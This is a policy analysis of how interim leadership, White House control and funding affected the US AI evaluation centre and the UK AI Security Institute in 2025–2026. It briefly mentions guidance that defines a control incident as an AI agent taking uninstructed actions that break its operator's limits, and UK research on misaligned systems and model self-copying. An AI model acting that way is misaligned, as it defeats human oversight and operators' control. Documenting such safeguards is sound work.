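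Delegation is simpler at the US centre. Its director has no powers reserved by statute, only those that the commerce secretary and the head of NIST delegate. When Fall left, those powers still belonged to his superiors, who could use them or give them to someone else. The centre's agreements with companies did not lapse, and staff could continue any work they already had permission to do.

Outsiders may not know which officials have been given which powers. In 2025, a company that wanted new testing terms could reasonably have wondered whether the centre's chief of staff could agree to them or whether the acting head of NIST had to. Either arrangement could have been lawful, but pre-release testing rarely leaves enough time to send every decision upwards.

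The commerce secretary reportedly invited White House officials, including Michael Kratsios, to co-manage the centre. The usual presumption that officials may delegate their powers covers subordinates, but Kratsios, unlike the centre's staff, does not work for the commerce secretary. Someone at NIST or Commerce therefore probably keeps the power to sign the centre's agreements and approve its spending.

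### Two posts held by one person

A deputy who becomes acting head often keeps the deputy's work too. Raman's dual role is less usual, because he runs all of NIST while standing in for someone two ranks below the commerce secretary.

He cannot have much time for the centre. If he gave it one day a week, as an illustration, he would have spent about twenty working days on it between 20 July and 5 December, roughly what a full-time director works in a month. That might be enough to approve reports and sign agreements that others had prepared. It would leave little time for recruiting scientists or getting to know the companies, both of which need his attention even when he has nothing to sign.

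The arrangement has an advantage for the centre's staff. Their acting director is a Senate-confirmed official who reports directly to the commerce secretary, and he can immediately settle anything that needs NIST's agreement, whereas a separate director would have to persuade him first.

Combining the two posts also weakens the centre's independence, mainly by removing that argument. If a separate director wants to publish a finding and the head of NIST objects, each has to give reasons, and the director can complain to others if the decision seems wrong. When one person holds both posts, he may settle the matter without anyone else knowing there was a conflict. The same applies to disputes over the centre's share of the budget.

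The effect of White House pressure is harder to judge. Raman may be better placed to resist it than a junior director, because dismissing the confirmed head of NIST would attract more attention and require another nomination. But a quarrel over one AI report could weaken his position in negotiations over the rest of NIST's work. A separate director could take some of the blame and, if necessary, resign without leaving NIST leaderless.

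### Why governments use acting heads

O'Connell's *Actings*, a 2020 article in the Columbia Law Review, combines legal analysis with new data on Cabinet-level vacancies. In her account, acting officials are often a necessary stopgap, but presidents can also use them to get around the Senate. A deputy who fills in for a few months while the Senate considers a nominee is very different from an outsider whom the president installs without planning to nominate anyone, even though both have the same title.

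O'Connell also considered whether the Act applies when a president fires an official, since it refers to officials who die, resign or are "otherwise unable" to serve. If it does, a president can dismiss a confirmed official and choose a temporary replacement without asking the Senate. She concluded that the Act's wording, its history and policy considerations favour applying it. The question is relevant to the White House cyber office because the White House reportedly forced out Sean Cairncross.

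There is a good case for acting heads. The deputy can take over the same day, already knows the staff and their unfinished work, and may understand the subject better than an outside appointee. An acting head also gives a department time to choose carefully. The Burns episode shows the risk of moving too fast. A few more weeks under a known acting director might have spared the centre an appointment that the administration reversed within days.

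An acting head's expertise depends on who gets the job, though, and a president may bring in a Senate-confirmed official from an unrelated agency. According to Lawfare's *Pulte’s Appointment Shows Flaws in the Vacancies Act* (2026), which cites O'Connell, an acting head need not meet a post's legal qualifications unless the statute explicitly extends them to acting officials. The article suggests that Congress require all acting officials to come from the agency with the vacancy.

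Presidents can also leave a post without a confirmed holder for strategic reasons, as Christina Kinane argues in *Control without Confirmation* (American Political Science Review, 2021). She collected data on vacancies in Senate-confirmed posts across the 15 executive departments from 1977 to 2016, recording whether the president had used an interim appointee or left the post empty. In her theory, an empty post can suit a president who wants an agency to do less. A president who wants it to do more needs somebody in charge, and an interim appointee can start work without the concessions that confirmation might require.

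Her main result supports the second part. Presidents were more likely to use interim appointees in posts that could do a lot to advance policies the president wanted to expand. This is a pattern across many vacancies, so it can't establish why a president left any particular post open. Interim appointees may also be more common in important posts because the work there can't be delayed.

Kinane's argument applies only partly to the US centre, where there is no Senate vote to avoid. An administration could still prefer a vacancy because it gives senior officials more direct control. The reported plan to bring the centre's leaders closer to the White House fits that explanation. But the department tried to fill the post twice in April 2026, and a Commerce official said in July that Raman was already reviewing candidates. Slow or disorganised recruitment explains the vacancy at least as well,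 unless evidence emerges that officials turned down suitable people or stopped looking.

### Interim heads in Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the Vacancies Reform Act, because Parliament does not confirm civil servants. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, when ministries recruit from outside the civil service, they must normally select on merit through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates this recruitment, allows exceptions, including temporary appointments of up to two years without a competition. A ministry can also promote an existing civil servant temporarily. These rules do not cancel an interim head's decisions if the appointment lasts too long. British officials generally exercise powers that belong to the secretary of state, so an interim director of the UK institute can have the same legal authority as a permanent one.

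## Did the US centre's work and credibility suffer, and was the vacancy the cause?

The US centre kept publishing evaluations and guidance while it had no permanent director. The sharpest restriction on its work came in June 2026, when Chris Fall was in post and officials above him ordered the centre to stop publishing reports on AI models. The turnover may have made the centre easier to overrule, but the evidence better supports other causes for most of the damage that outsiders can document.

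### What the centre published under each head

The table sorts the centre's public output by release date. It draws mainly on NIST's running list of the centre's news and on older entries NIST posted during Elizabeth Kelly's tenure.

| Period | Published evaluations | Guidance | Agreements | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly in post, Feb 2024 – Feb 2025 (12 months) | Joint pre-release tests with the UK institute | Two public drafts of risk guidelines for developers | OpenAI and Anthropic | No figure; most staff on probation |
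| No permanent director, Feb 2025 – Apr 2026 (14½ months) | Several DeepSeek models (30 Sep 2025); Kimi K2 Thinking (tested Nov 2025) | Draft on automated benchmarks; reports on statistics and on AI after deployment | Memoranda with three frontier developers in force by March 2026; General Services Administration; OpenMined | No figure; recruiting in Dec 2025 |
| Fall in post, Apr – Jul 2026 (3 months) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (1 May); GLM-5.2 (17 July) | None listed | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Probably fewer than about 80 |
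| Arvind Raman acting, Jul – Dec 2026 (4½ months) | Kimi K3, with the UK institute (23 July); GLM-5.3 (after 14 Aug) | Practices for AI incidents (Oct); draft on measuring uplift (24 Nov) | None listed | No figure; unspecified departures |

The list is incomplete. For example, it omits the evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which has its own page, so a missing entry is weak evidence that the centre did nothing. The staff estimate comes from Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which put the UK institute's staff at more than three times the centre's. The UK institute had around 250 people, so the centre probably had fewer than about 80.

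By publication date, the centre released two evaluations in fourteen and a half months without a permanent director, two in Fall's three months, and two in the four and a half months after he left. Fall's time looks by far the most productive, but publication dates show only roughly who was in charge when the work was done. According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, the centre tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026. It published the results eight days after Fall's selection was announced, so staff had probably done much of the work before he arrived. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, and Fall resigned on 20 July, about halfway through the week in which staff tested it.

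If each report is credited to the period when staff probably did most of the work, the counts are three, two and one. Fall's rate is still the highest, though one report more or fewer would change it a lot. The timing of reports also depends on when Chinese companies release strong models, and two did so within a month of each other that summer. Guidance followed the opposite pattern, with three documents during the long vacancy and none listed under Fall. In early February, Smith (2026) reported on one of the three, a draft guide to testing language models automatically, in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*.

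The worst stretch for evaluations was the start of the long vacancy. The list has none for the almost eight months between Kelly's departure and 30 September 2025. The vacancy may have contributed to this gap, but in the same months the staff faced possible mass dismissals, the commerce secretary changed the centre's remit and name, and the White House issued an AI Action Plan that gave the centre seventeen tasks. Any of these could have delayed a report.

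A larger change was in which models the centre wrote about. Under Kelly, it published results of pre-release tests on American models. Every evaluation on the list since then is of a Chinese model, with American models included only for comparison. The administration openly chose this emphasis. In March 2026, NIST told its advisory committee that the centre had five focus areas, including tracking competition with China and shaping the international environment so that other countries adopt American AI. A permanent director would have had much the same instructions.

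### Did the quality fall?

The published reports give little sign that the centre's work and credibility suffered. While it had no permanent director, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable model from a Chinese company at the time of the model's release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the fullest recent example of its work. The 21-page report is dated 8 July, three weeks after the Chinese company Z.ai released the model, and covers general ability, cyber ability, security and safeguards. The centre found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released seven months before, and that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models.

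The next assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), came out faster and was narrower. It appeared one week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and three days after Fall's resignation. The testers used two exercises. In one, they gave the model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and measured how far it got in turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, whereas the most capable models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

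The second exercise used a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into fully, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers called their results preliminary and warned that the network had no active defenders and a path its builders had put there on purpose. Moonshot planned to make the model freely downloadable by 27 July, after which it could not be withdrawn, so the public had about four days' warning.

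The guidance written under Raman also deals with a current problem. In October the centre, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). It defines a control incident as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The ten voluntary practices range from restricting an agent's network access to notifying the government. In November NIST opened a further draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI helps people with a task.

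Some NIST output from these months came from teams outside the centre. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), for instance, came from the agency's cybersecurity programme. It covered a May workshop with more than 400 participants, and counting it would overstate what the centre produced under Raman.

### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the report, identified one of those officials as Sean Cairncross, then national cyber director. The centre was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Fall had been in post for about seven weeks.

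The stated concern was national security. Officials feared that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons, and Anthropic's Mythos had added to this fear. Mythos was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and the company had at first given it only to selected organisations so that they could look for such flaws.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It set up a voluntary process in which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before a wider release. According to a letter published by the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA were to build a classified process for measuring a model's cyber ability and decide which models it would cover. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and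 researchers.

The Commerce Department had only a consultative role in designing the process, according to *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work the centre already did. In November NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still described the centre as leading evaluations of national-security risks, but only unclassified ones.

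It is unclear how much publishing the order stopped. On 17 July, 38 days after the Journal's story, CAISI (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment, and the Kimi K3 report followed within a week. The entry on GLM-5.3 must be later still, because Z.ai released that model on 14 August. ABC News's November report that the centre had stopped publishing its research was therefore too broad. It fits reports on American models better, but those had disappeared from the list long before June. The order may have blocked planned reports on Mythos or other American models, or officials may have relaxed it for Chinese ones, but neither has been publicly confirmed.

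The security argument has some merit. A hostile government could use a report that ranks American models with their safeguards off to decide which one is most worth stealing. A report on a Chinese model that anyone can download is mainly useful as a warning to the model's users. That would explain why officials allowed the second kind of report but not the first, although commercial or political reasons would produce the same pattern. The argument is weaker where the UK institute publishes comparable results about the same American models, as it has done since. An adversary can then get much the same information anyway, and the American public has to rely on a foreign government for it.

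### Two letters from Congress

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter on 26 June. He accepted that the NSA's expertise was essential, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the administration to let the centre keep working alongside the other agencies and to publish "to the extent possible". Budd did not mention the centre's leadership. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios at the White House, presumably because he thought the decision was theirs, and only copied in the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

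Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August, after Fall had left. In the letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), he linked the centre's unstable leadership to a change in its reports. Under the AI Action Plan, the centre was to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions and publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna cited press reports that recent evaluations no longer included such findings. He asked Lutnick to justify the removal of Burns and Fall, the missing web page on company agreements and the halt in publishing, and to answer by 1 September.

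The GLM-5.2 assessment supports part of his complaint, since its main findings cover ability, security and safeguards but not censorship. But the centre finished that report on 8 July, when it had a director. The letter is therefore better evidence of a gap in the reports than of its cause. Officials may have chosen to leave censorship out, the centre may have lacked staff, or it may have judged cyber risks more urgent.

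No published reply to either letter is known. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, had told the Journal in June that Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed. She neither denied nor defended the order. Both letters rely on the Journal's story, which used unnamed sources, so they show concern in both parties but add little independent confirmation that the order existed.

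### Would a permanent director have prevented the halt?

The timing suggests that the vacancy was not the main cause. The centre published work on DeepSeek without a permanent director, received the order under a permanent director, and published work on Kimi K3 days after he left. If the vacancy had stopped publication, the halt should have come in 2025 or after July 2026.

Control from above fits the facts better. At least one of the officials who gave the instruction outranked Fall and worked outside his department, and Lutnick had reportedly already invited that official to help manage the centre. The new testing process also supports this explanation. CISA, one of the three bodies that received the work, had lost a third of its staff and had been without a Senate-confirmed head since Trump took office, as the Brennan Center noted. If the administration had been moving work away because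 the centre's leadership was unstable, it would be unlikely to have chosen CISA.

Just before the halt, alarm over Mythos gave officials a reason to keep results secret, and Executive Order 14409 gave the work to agencies used to secrecy. Either change could have led to a pause regardless of who ran the centre. The centre's small budget probably limited its output throughout, but there is no sign that the budget changed in June, so it can't explain why publishing stopped then.

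There is still a reasonable case that unstable leadership contributed to the pause in publication. Fall was new, and the official above him at NIST was acting. A director with two years in the job might have known which senator to call, or might have persuaded Cairncross to exempt routine reports. Publication resumed 17 days after Raman took office as NIST's confirmed head, which fits the idea that a permanent superior gave the centre some protection. But that was also three weeks after Budd's letter and six weeks into work on the executive order. There is no public account of who approved the GLM-5.2 report, and without one these explanations can't be told apart.

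### Standing with AI companies

Companies kept signing agreements with the centre while its leadership changed. By March 2026, after more than a year without a permanent director, it had memoranda with three frontier developers and had agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, evaluate AI products before agencies use them. That month NIST announced a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, to support its work on AI security and evaluation. This is fairly good evidence that the vacancy did not stop the centre from making commitments, though it does not show how long each took to negotiate.

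Transformer reported that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the section of its website that described the new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The removal does not cancel the agreements, and two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models. But it is now harder for outsiders to know what the companies have promised.

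OpenAI called for a stronger centre in the week before the Journal's story, and ABC News reported that the company wanted policymakers to give the centre more money. OpenAI would have little reason to ask for this if it thought the testers were incompetent. However, it might also prefer a voluntary federal tester to a regulator with legal powers, so its support is only partial evidence that it thinks well of the centre's work.

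The US centre compares poorly with the UK institute in published model reports. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had found and none from the US centre. The reports don't show whether the centre found fewer problems or sent its findings privately and never asked for credit. The UK institute also had far more money and staff. Fall's departure can't be the reason for the difference, because the companies published these reports while he was in post or shortly before.

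### Influence over decisions

The centre had little effect on the government's most important model decisions of 2026. It appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export controls cut off foreign nationals' access to Mythos and Fable, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on what the model could do. But Transformer described the decision to impose them as the result of a struggle between people close to the president, and the evaluations seem to have had little influence on it. When the administration reconsidered, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

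The centre also had little part in the administration's decisions to delay and then approve GPT-5.6. Having a permanent director evidently did not give it much say. Nobody deciding on a release had to wait for the centre's findings or explain why they had set them aside. The centre was not completely excluded, since officials were reportedly planning a "crucial" role for it in voluntary standards for AI models.

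The voluntary accord that Trump reached with six AI developers in September moved more of the work outside the centre. Daws reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026) that the Super Intelligence Force would carry out the accord, and that its head, Jay Clayton, might let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Helping industry write voluntary standards is one of the centre's main duties, so such a body could become its partner or take over part of its job. Stan, in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), listed Clayton, Ferguson, Michael and Kupor as the leaders, but not Lutnick or Raman, and noted that the Force has no statutory authority.

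By early November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises. The centre has the agreements and the testers for that work, yet it has no public role in the accord. A permanent director might have lobbied for one in September. Raman could also have done so, if he had enough time while running NIST.

The security agencies still treat the centre as a useful partner. The NSA's announcement of the October guidance on AI incidents lists the centre as a co-author, along with CISA and the NSA's own Super Intelligence Security Center (NSA, 2026). The NSA's centre is also a potential competitor, since it belongs to an agency with a classified testing role and a much larger workforce.

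### Money and recruitment

ABC News gives the centre's budget as $10 million a year and Transformer as about $15 million. Both can be right, because Congress appropriated $10 million and the centre also received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The appropriation plus half the loan comes to $15 million for the year.

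The two outlets' comparisons with Britain are also consistent. ABC News's one-eighth ratio implies roughly $80 million for the UK institute, and Transformer's ratio of almost six to one implies a little under $90 million. Either gap is too large to be explained by a few months without a director, although a settled director might have done more to narrow it. Lawmakers have proposed a larger budget, but the US centre can't use the increase to hire until Congress provides the money.

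The centre kept recruiting during the long vacancy. In December 2025 NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited engineers, biologists and cyber experts to apply for work in San Francisco or Washington, and described the centre as a "startup within government". A later job notice sought technical staff for the team that assesses frontier models. NIST issued it under a power to hire quickly where there is a "severe shortage of candidates". That phrase refers to whole occupations, so it isn't evidence that applicants were avoiding the centre in particular.

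The terms in the notice might put people off regardless of who was director. Appointments could be extended for up to four years. New staff might have to serve a trial year, after which their employment would end unless officials certified in writing that keeping them served the public interest. An engineer leaving a secure job at an AI company would want to know who would make that case a year later, and in 2026 nobody could have told them with confidence.

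There is little evidence of staff losses. ABC News reported that the centre had "experienced departures" but did not say how many people had left, when, or why. Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, was still head of AI safety in July, and Transformer described the staff as among the strongest technical people in Washington. Counts of technical staff before and after each change of director would be much better evidence, but none are public.

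### Standing with other countries

The US centre founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, in Kelly's last months as director. The network has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. According to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*, its ten members include the European Union, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. The members published their shared advice on automated testing during the long vacancy, so the centre was still taking part in joint technical work at that time.

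The Kimi K3 assessment is stronger evidence about the closest of these relationships, the one with the British institute. British testers put their institute's name on the assessment alongside the centre's just after the American director had resigned and soon after officials had restricted what the centre could publish. The two institutes also have a memorandum on sharing research and tests. No ally has publicly withdrawn from joint work.

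American policy may be a bigger obstacle to trust than the vacancy. According to NIST's page on the centre, its job includes guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and helping to ensure US "dominance" of international standards. Partners can still run tests with the centre, but these aims give them a reason to be careful about what they share with it, even if the post were filled.

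### Could officials alter the findings?

The critics' fear that officials might mute the centre's findings has some support. The Journal reported a pause in publishing, and findings on censorship are absent from at least one report where Khanna expected them. There is no documented case of an official changing a result or a conclusion against the testers' judgement.

Outsiders could detect alterations more easily in some reports than in others. To alter the Kimi K3 assessment, officials would have needed the UK institute's agreement or risked a public disagreement. The UK institute also runs its own tests on some models that the centre assesses alone. In July, UK AISI published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it chose as candidates for the most cyber-capable open model at their release. The centre judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it was released.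 A large, unexplained gap between the two institutes' results on the same model would have been a warning sign.

Private reports on unreleased American models are harder to check because only the developer and a few officials see them, and neither has much reason to complain publicly if someone softens a conclusion. The informal line to the White House adds to the risk because an official could ask for a change without putting it in writing. Supporters of the closer relationship say it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That benefit is as speculative as the harm, and the centre could receive it without giving White House staff any say over its reports' conclusions.

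## How have other countries' AI institutes handled interim heads and changes of ministry?

The UK institute is the fullest comparison with the US centre. An interim director ran it for about eleven months from September 2025, under a director general who was also an interim. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the ministry that housed the institute. The institute kept testing models and publishing results throughout. It had far more money than the US centre and closer ties to the head of government.

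| Period | Head | Parent body | Link to the prime minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, as a taskforce | Ian Hogarth (chair) | Science ministry | Chair reported directly to the prime minister |
| Nov 2023 – Aug 2025 | Oliver Ilott | Science ministry | Until July 2024, through the prime minister's AI adviser, who had led the institute's creation |
| Sep 2025 – Aug 2026 | Adam Beaumont (interim) | Science ministry, abolished July 2026 | Chief technology officer was also the prime minister's AI adviser |
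| Since Aug 2026 | Henry de Zoete | Cabinet Office | Institute moved into the prime minister's part of government |

### From taskforce to institute

The UK institute began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, a permanent body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). This put senior civil servants and a secretary of state between the institute's director and the prime minister.

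In practice, the institute stayed close to Downing Street because of the people involved. Ilott, the founding director, had been deputy principal private secretary to the prime minister, one of the officials who run the prime minister's office day to day. Hogarth stayed on as chair. According to his Oxford Martin School biography, Henry de Zoete led the effort to set up the institute while he was the prime minister's AI adviser, a post he held until July 2024.

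The founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that only governments could run evaluations involving national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. That argument tied the institute to the intelligence agencies from the start.

In February 2025, ministers tied the UK's AI Safety Institute more closely to security work. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle announced that it would be renamed the AI Security Institute. He said the new name matched what most people would expect such a body to do, and that its staff were not looking into freedom of speech. According to a statement published by UK Parliament later that month, a new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and the institute would build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre.

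The institute had a permanent director at the time, so a leadership gap can't explain the change. In *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, Hersey (2025) interpreted the later appointment of Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, as a further step towards security and defence and away from safety. But ministers had chosen that direction seven months before the appointment, and Beaumont's background suited it.

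The institute's research also changed less than its name. While Beaumont was in charge, UK AISI published a description of its work that still included alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended), human control of misaligned systems, and the ability of models to copy themselves. The description doesn't show how many people worked on each topic, so some resources may have moved towards cyber and criminal misuse.

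### Eleven months under an interim director

In August 2025, Ilott became interim director general for AI at DSIT, and Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, became the prime minister's AI adviser as well. Beaumont arrived in September. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that he had worked in government since 2007 and had led an AI research laboratory.

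The handover was easy for the institute because it had a named replacement within weeks and the founding director moved to the post immediately above, where the institute was one of his two listed responsibilities. Beaumont could therefore ask his own manager why the institute had made a particular promise to a company. At the US centre, Elizabeth Kelly left government, the official above her was new and temporary, and nobody publicly took her place.

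In other respects Britain's chain of command was about as unsettled as the American one. For several months the institute had an interim head, an interim director general above that head, and a new minister. Dunton (2026), in *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*, reported in late February that the ministry was advertising for a permanent director general, about six months after Ilott had taken the job temporarily. The ministry's annual report, DSIT (2026), records a change of secretary of state, new priorities in December 2025 and a restructuring in April 2026 that folded the AI group into a broader one for emerging technology.

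The institute's output is harder to measure than its publicity suggests. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) lists ten achievements, including tests of more than 30 advanced models, a persuasion study with over 76,000 participants published in *Science*, and the government's first Frontier AI Trends Report. Beaumont, the interim director, had joined only a few months before. Much of the work must have started under Ilott, and the Trends Report drew on two years of testing.

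The count of models tested is also cumulative, so it can't show whether testing sped up or slowed down after Beaumont arrived. He gave the figure as "more than 30" in December 2025, and DSIT used the same figure in a report covering the year to March 2026.

What companies agreed to while he was in charge is better evidence. In November 2025 the institute began a research partnership with Google DeepMind that included shared data and joint publications. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release. Both were among the most sensitive models of the year. If Anthropic had been worried about the institute having a temporary head, it could have delayed or limited access, but it apparently did neither.

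The minister had an interest in praising a government body, but OpenAI and Anthropic also credited the institute with finding vulnerabilities in their models. There is no comparable record of problems caused by Beaumont's interim status. The closest thing to a problem is that he left for GCHQ just as he had learned the job, and took his relationships with companies and officials with him.

### What kept output high?

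Money is the most obvious explanation. UK AISI reported funding of £66 million a year, with long-term commitments and priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion. It could also award more than £15 million in research grants. The grant money alone exceeds the US centre's total funding for 2026, though it may be spread over several years. Beaumont inherited these resources, so he did not have to negotiate for them in his first months, when a temporary head is least able to bargain.

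The institute had also solved a recruitment problem before Beaumont came. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) reports that the institute approached the regulator in 2024 because it wanted to hire some of the most sought-after people in their fields, who had their own expectations of how recruitment works. By March 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, which announced the departure of one of the institute's strategy officials, reports that the institute grew from dozens of staff to hundreds during her two years there, roughly half of which were under Beaumont. This growth suggests that candidates did not wait to learn who the permanent director would be.

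A group of senior scientists below the director stayed when Ilott left. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist and Chris Summerfield was a research director. Between them they had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They could decide which tests were worth running and judge the results without much help from a director whose background was in intelligence. This probably explains most of the continuity in the science. It explains less of the gap between the two countries, because the US centre also had respected technical staff and continued testing.

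Leung's second job, as the prime minister's AI adviser, is the most unusual part of the British arrangement. According to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025), she reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and split her time between Downing Street and the institute. An important finding could reach the prime minister through someone who understood how the institute had produced it. Beaumont did not have to build access to the prime minister himself, and companies could see that the institute had it.

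The arrangement also had drawbacks. The institute had only part of its chief technology officer's time while its director was new. Her advisory work also went well beyond safety. When she stepped down, ministers credited her with helping to establish AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract data centres and investment, and with securing an AI agreement with Ukraine. Promoting AI investment while overseeing tests of AI companies' products creates a possible conflict of interest, even if it is handled well. No public evidence suggests that it affected a result.

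These factors were all present at once, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed, but the timing helps a little. Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would give up both full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. Two months later the prime minister was quoting the institute's advice to Parliament. The institute's access therefore did not depend only on her dual role, although by then the institute had moved into the prime minister's part of government.

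The British case also does not show whether an interim head can resist political pressure. White House officials told the US centre to stop publishing, and its director could not or did not prevent it. No British minister is known to have given Beaumont a similar order.

### A new prime minister abolishes the ministry

On 22 July 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) set out how Burnham would divide DSIT's work. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and most digital policy went to the culture department. The institute went to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the civil service's use of AI. A new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet would combine Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office.

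The government reasoned that technology is part of every industry and public service, so a separate department for it made little sense. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government think tank, Dunlop argued that the decision was a mistake. Dunlop said that DSIT had only just recovered from the disruption of its creation, and that Burnham could have backed it more strongly if he thought it lacked influence. The AI minister would also now have responsibilities in two departments, neither of which would contain the Government Digital Service.

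In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) quoted critics of both the old department and the new arrangement. Gavin Freeguard had listed low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress among DSIT's problems. A consultant who works closely with the government told Ball he had given up on getting any work done before September or October.

Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported on 11 September that ministers had still not decided where a small number of policy areas would go, and that some policy staff did not know where they would work. The institute's own destination was clear by then, but some of its natural partners had ended up elsewhere. Cyber security policy went to the culture department and AI infrastructure to the business department, while a taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance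 took charge of overall AI strategy.

UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that de Zoete had become the institute's director, Nate Burnikell had become chief strategy officer, and Beaumont was returning to GCHQ. Leung then left her full-time roles. Between 22 July and the end of September, the institute changed its parent body, its director and its chief technology officer. The announcement about Leung promised a new adviser to the prime minister "in due course" but did not name a new chief technology officer.

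The institute's leadership changed more than the US centre's did in the same ten weeks, but it lost much less knowledge than the job changes would suggest, because the new leaders already knew the institute. De Zoete had helped create it. Burnikell had been head of safety in the original taskforce and then held several senior posts at the institute, most recently deputy director of its research unit, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. Leung stayed on as vice-chair.

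De Zoete had advised a Conservative prime minister, and a Labour government still made him director. The Civil Service's advert for the post, *Director AISI*, had invited outside applications, which gave candidates and ministers time to raise objections before anyone started work. In the United States, by contrast, the administration dropped Collin Burns within days, reportedly because of a previous employer.

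The institute kept publishing through the move. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the US centre came out on 23 July, the day after the Cabinet Office announcement. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) covered new technical guidance from the institute on 12 October, and the institute's tests of OpenAI's newest models appeared on 1 December. The consultant's pessimistic forecast may have been right for policy teams that ministers were splitting between departments, but the institute moved as a single unit, so its testers could keep the same colleagues and projects. Harm to recruitment or to long research programmes would take longer than four months to appear.

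The new reporting line is shorter, but some details are still unclear to outsiders. The July fact sheet places the institute in the Cabinet Office, while Koopman reports that it belongs to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which overlaps with the Cabinet Office. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works for both the prime minister's office and the business department, and Ball questioned how much AI policy he would oversee day to day. On 30 November, more than four months after the prime minister abolished DSIT, the institute's website still described it as part of that department.

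### Advice to the prime minister in public

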